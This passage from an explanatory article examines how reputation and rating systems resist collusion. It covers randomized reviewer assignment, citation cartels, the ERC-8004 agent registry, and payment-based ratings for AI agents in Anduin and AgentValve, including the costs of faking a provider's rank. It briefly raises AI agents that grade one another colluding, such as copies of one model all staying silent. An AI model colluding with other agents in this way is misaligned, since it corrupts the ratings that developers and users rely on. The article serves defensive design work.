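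Leniency may be harder to transfer. It works on human cartels partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An agent has no such fear unless its instructions or training give it something to lose. Copies of one model may also all confess or all stay silent.

### Assigning partners at random

Peer review offers a way to limit the gain from collusion without accusing anyone. In 2020 Jecmen and colleagues proposed assigning reviewers partly at random. Instead of simply choosing the assignment with the highest total similarity between reviewers and papers, the organiser first chooses a probability $F_{ij}$ for each reviewer *i* and paper *j* that solves

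$$\max_F \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}F_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le F_{ij} \le q$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity score. Further conditions give each paper enough reviewers and keep any reviewer from getting too many papers. The organiser then draws an assignment that matches these probabilities. If *q* is 0.5, a reviewer has at most an even chance of getting a particular paper, no matter how cleverly they bid. Jecmen and colleagues found that this limit preserved more than 90% of the best possible total similarity.

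The limit means that some papers lose their most suitable reviewer. It also protects less against large groups, because it applies to each reviewer separately. In the worst case, an author with four partners could still expect two of a paper's three reviewers to be among them.

In 2021, the AAAI conference used a simpler rule that stopped two reviewers from reviewing each other's papers. This blocks direct exchanges, but A can still review B's paper while B reviews C's and C reviews A's. An organiser could also ban cycles of three, but each ban removes more honest assignments, especially in small fields where the same few people are the experts on one another's work. Colluders can also return a favour at the next conference, which a rule covering a single conference can't prevent.

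A developer could use both methods when its agents grade one another, because it knows which agents exist and can decide who grades whom. The methods would help much less on an open registry. If colluders own 90% of the accounts, a random draw will pick a colluder nine times out of ten.

Clarivate could also limit the gain by capping the share of an impact factor that any single donor can supply. The *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* reportedly got 46% of its counted citations from *Optik*. With a cap of 10%, only six of every 46 citations from *Optik* would count, and the journal's impact factor would fall by 40% if no other donor exceeded the cap. Clarivate could apply the cap without deciding whether the journals had an agreement. But the cap would also penalise the crystallography journal for publishing a useful program, and a cartel could respond by recruiting more donors.

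### What would make a rating worth trusting?

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy rating, and the ERC-8004 registry meets none of them. They recommend changes to the standard for each problem they found, and they reported the problems to its proposers. Meeting the conditions would have costs of its own:

| Condition | A change that would help | Its cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
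| **Ratings use comparable units** | One fixed scale for each kind of rating | Less freedom to report unusual measurements |
| **No single rating can decide the score** | A cap on values, or a median instead of an average | Little help for an agent with only two ratings |
| **Ratings come from real dealings** | The contract checks that the reviewer paid the agent | Almost all existing ratings would disappear, and free services couldn't get any |
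| **Faking a reputation is expensive** | A fee or deposit for each rating | Honest reviewers would have less reason to rate |

Even a verified payment is weak evidence if an agent's owner can pay the agent from another account, because the owner keeps the money and loses only the transaction fee. A better rating would count a payment only if the payer also has a connection to somebody the customer already trusts, and that connection is hard to create.

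### Maximum flow with four nodes

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a rating from AI agents' payments for online services, without reviews. Each buyer gets a personal ranking that starts from the providers they have already paid.

Suppose a buyer has paid a trusted provider $10, and a second account has paid the trusted provider $3 and a new provider $5. Anduin treats these payments as three pipes in a row, each with a capacity equal to the amount paid. The new provider's rating is the maximum flow, which is the largest amount that could run from the buyer to the new provider. Here it is $3, because the narrowest pipe carries only $3.

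Now suppose an attacker controls the second account and the new provider:

| What the attacker does | Buyer to trusted provider | Second account to trusted provider | Second account to new provider | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | $10 | $3 | $5 | 3 |
| **Pays its own provider another $1,000** | $10 | $3 | $1,005 | 3 |
| **Pays the trusted provider another $4** | $10 | $7 | $1,005 | 7 |
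| **Pays the trusted provider another $20** | $10 | $27 | $1,005 | 10 |

The $1,000 payment returns to the attacker but doesn't improve the rating. Only payments to the trusted provider improve it, and the attacker doesn't get those back. Splitting the original $3 among 100 accounts wouldn't help, because the 100 pipes would still carry only $3 in total.

With many routes, the maximum flow is the most that could run through all of them together without exceeding any pipe's capacity. It can't be larger than the total capacity of any set of pipes that separates the buyer from the new provider. Since the attacker's accounts connect to the buyer only through trusted providers, Ramji and colleagues can prove that

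$$\text{rating} \le \sum_{b'}\sum_{p} w(b',p)$$

where *b′* runs over the attacker's accounts, *p* over the buyer's trusted providers, and *w* is the amount that the account paid the provider. The proof assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, and that the attacker controls none of the trusted ones.

### How much harder is it to cheat?

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent. They calculated ratings from 90 days of this data and checked which new provider each buyer paid in the following 30 days. They could use only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because most bought nothing in those 30 days or tried no new provider that already had at least two customers.

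Plain maximum flow is hard to manipulate but not very informative. Many providers reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending, and ties of this kind affected 78% of buyers. An amplified version therefore widens the pipe from the buyer to a trusted provider when several of that provider's customers have also paid the candidate. The researchers compared both with a count of each provider's customers and with collaborative filtering, which counts only customers who share a provider with the buyer:

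| Rating method | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of ranking first for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching everyone's top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of customers** | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| **Collaborative filtering** | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| **Plain maximum flow** | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| **Amplified maximum flow** | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version of maximum flow predicted buyers' choices about as well as collaborative filtering, but faking first place cost 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, was 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. Under plain maximum flow, faking first place cost 11% of that spending, or 13 times as much as under collaborative filtering. Ranking by customer count looks safest only because a provider must overtake an extremely popular rival to reach first place, and faking a place in the top ten costs just $848.

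An attacker who chooses its victims pays much less than 20%. Under the amplified version, an attacker could put a fake provider first in the largest buyer's ranking for $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. The stated costs may also be too high, because the attacker receives real services that it could use or resell. If a trusted provider joined the scheme and returned the payments, the attack would cost little more than the fees.

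The accuracy test is also limited because it measures whether a rating predicts which provider a buyer pays next, not whether the provider does good work. A provider that serves its first customers well and then starts to cheat would keep its rating for a while.

Counting the days on which an account paid a provider, instead of the dollars it paid, improved the predictions further, to 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues note that faking this measure takes time as well as fees. But an attacker with 100 accounts could have them all pay on the same day, so the time required would be a much smaller obstacle than it seems.

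### The price for newcomers

Ratings that depend on existing relationships make it hard for newcomers to start. In Anduin, a new provider has no rating until it receives payment from someone who shares a trusted provider with the buyer. A buyer with no history gets no ratings and may have to start with a vetted list of providers. An honest newcomer could get a rating the way an attacker would, by paying trusted providers from its own accounts, but a system that requires this is a poor measure of quality.

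AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, charges a new provider an explicit fee for its first link from one of the accounts assumed to be trustworthy. It then uses the network to limit losses rather than to rank providers. If honest agents have two links of $10 each to a dishonest group, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time, even if the group creates thousands of accounts that trust one another with $1,000 each.

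Each payment reserves capacity along its route. A satisfied or neutral buyer releases the capacity for later payments, while a complaint uses it up. This lets a dishonest buyer sabotage honest agents by complaining about good service, which exhausts the capacity between them. AgentValve limits the damage by making buyers earn capacity through payments to honest providers and by capping the length of each route. If routes have at most four links, each dollar that the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between them.

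Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum. That may be reasonable for a $50 purchase, but it is 4 to 21 times the median payment in Anduin's data.
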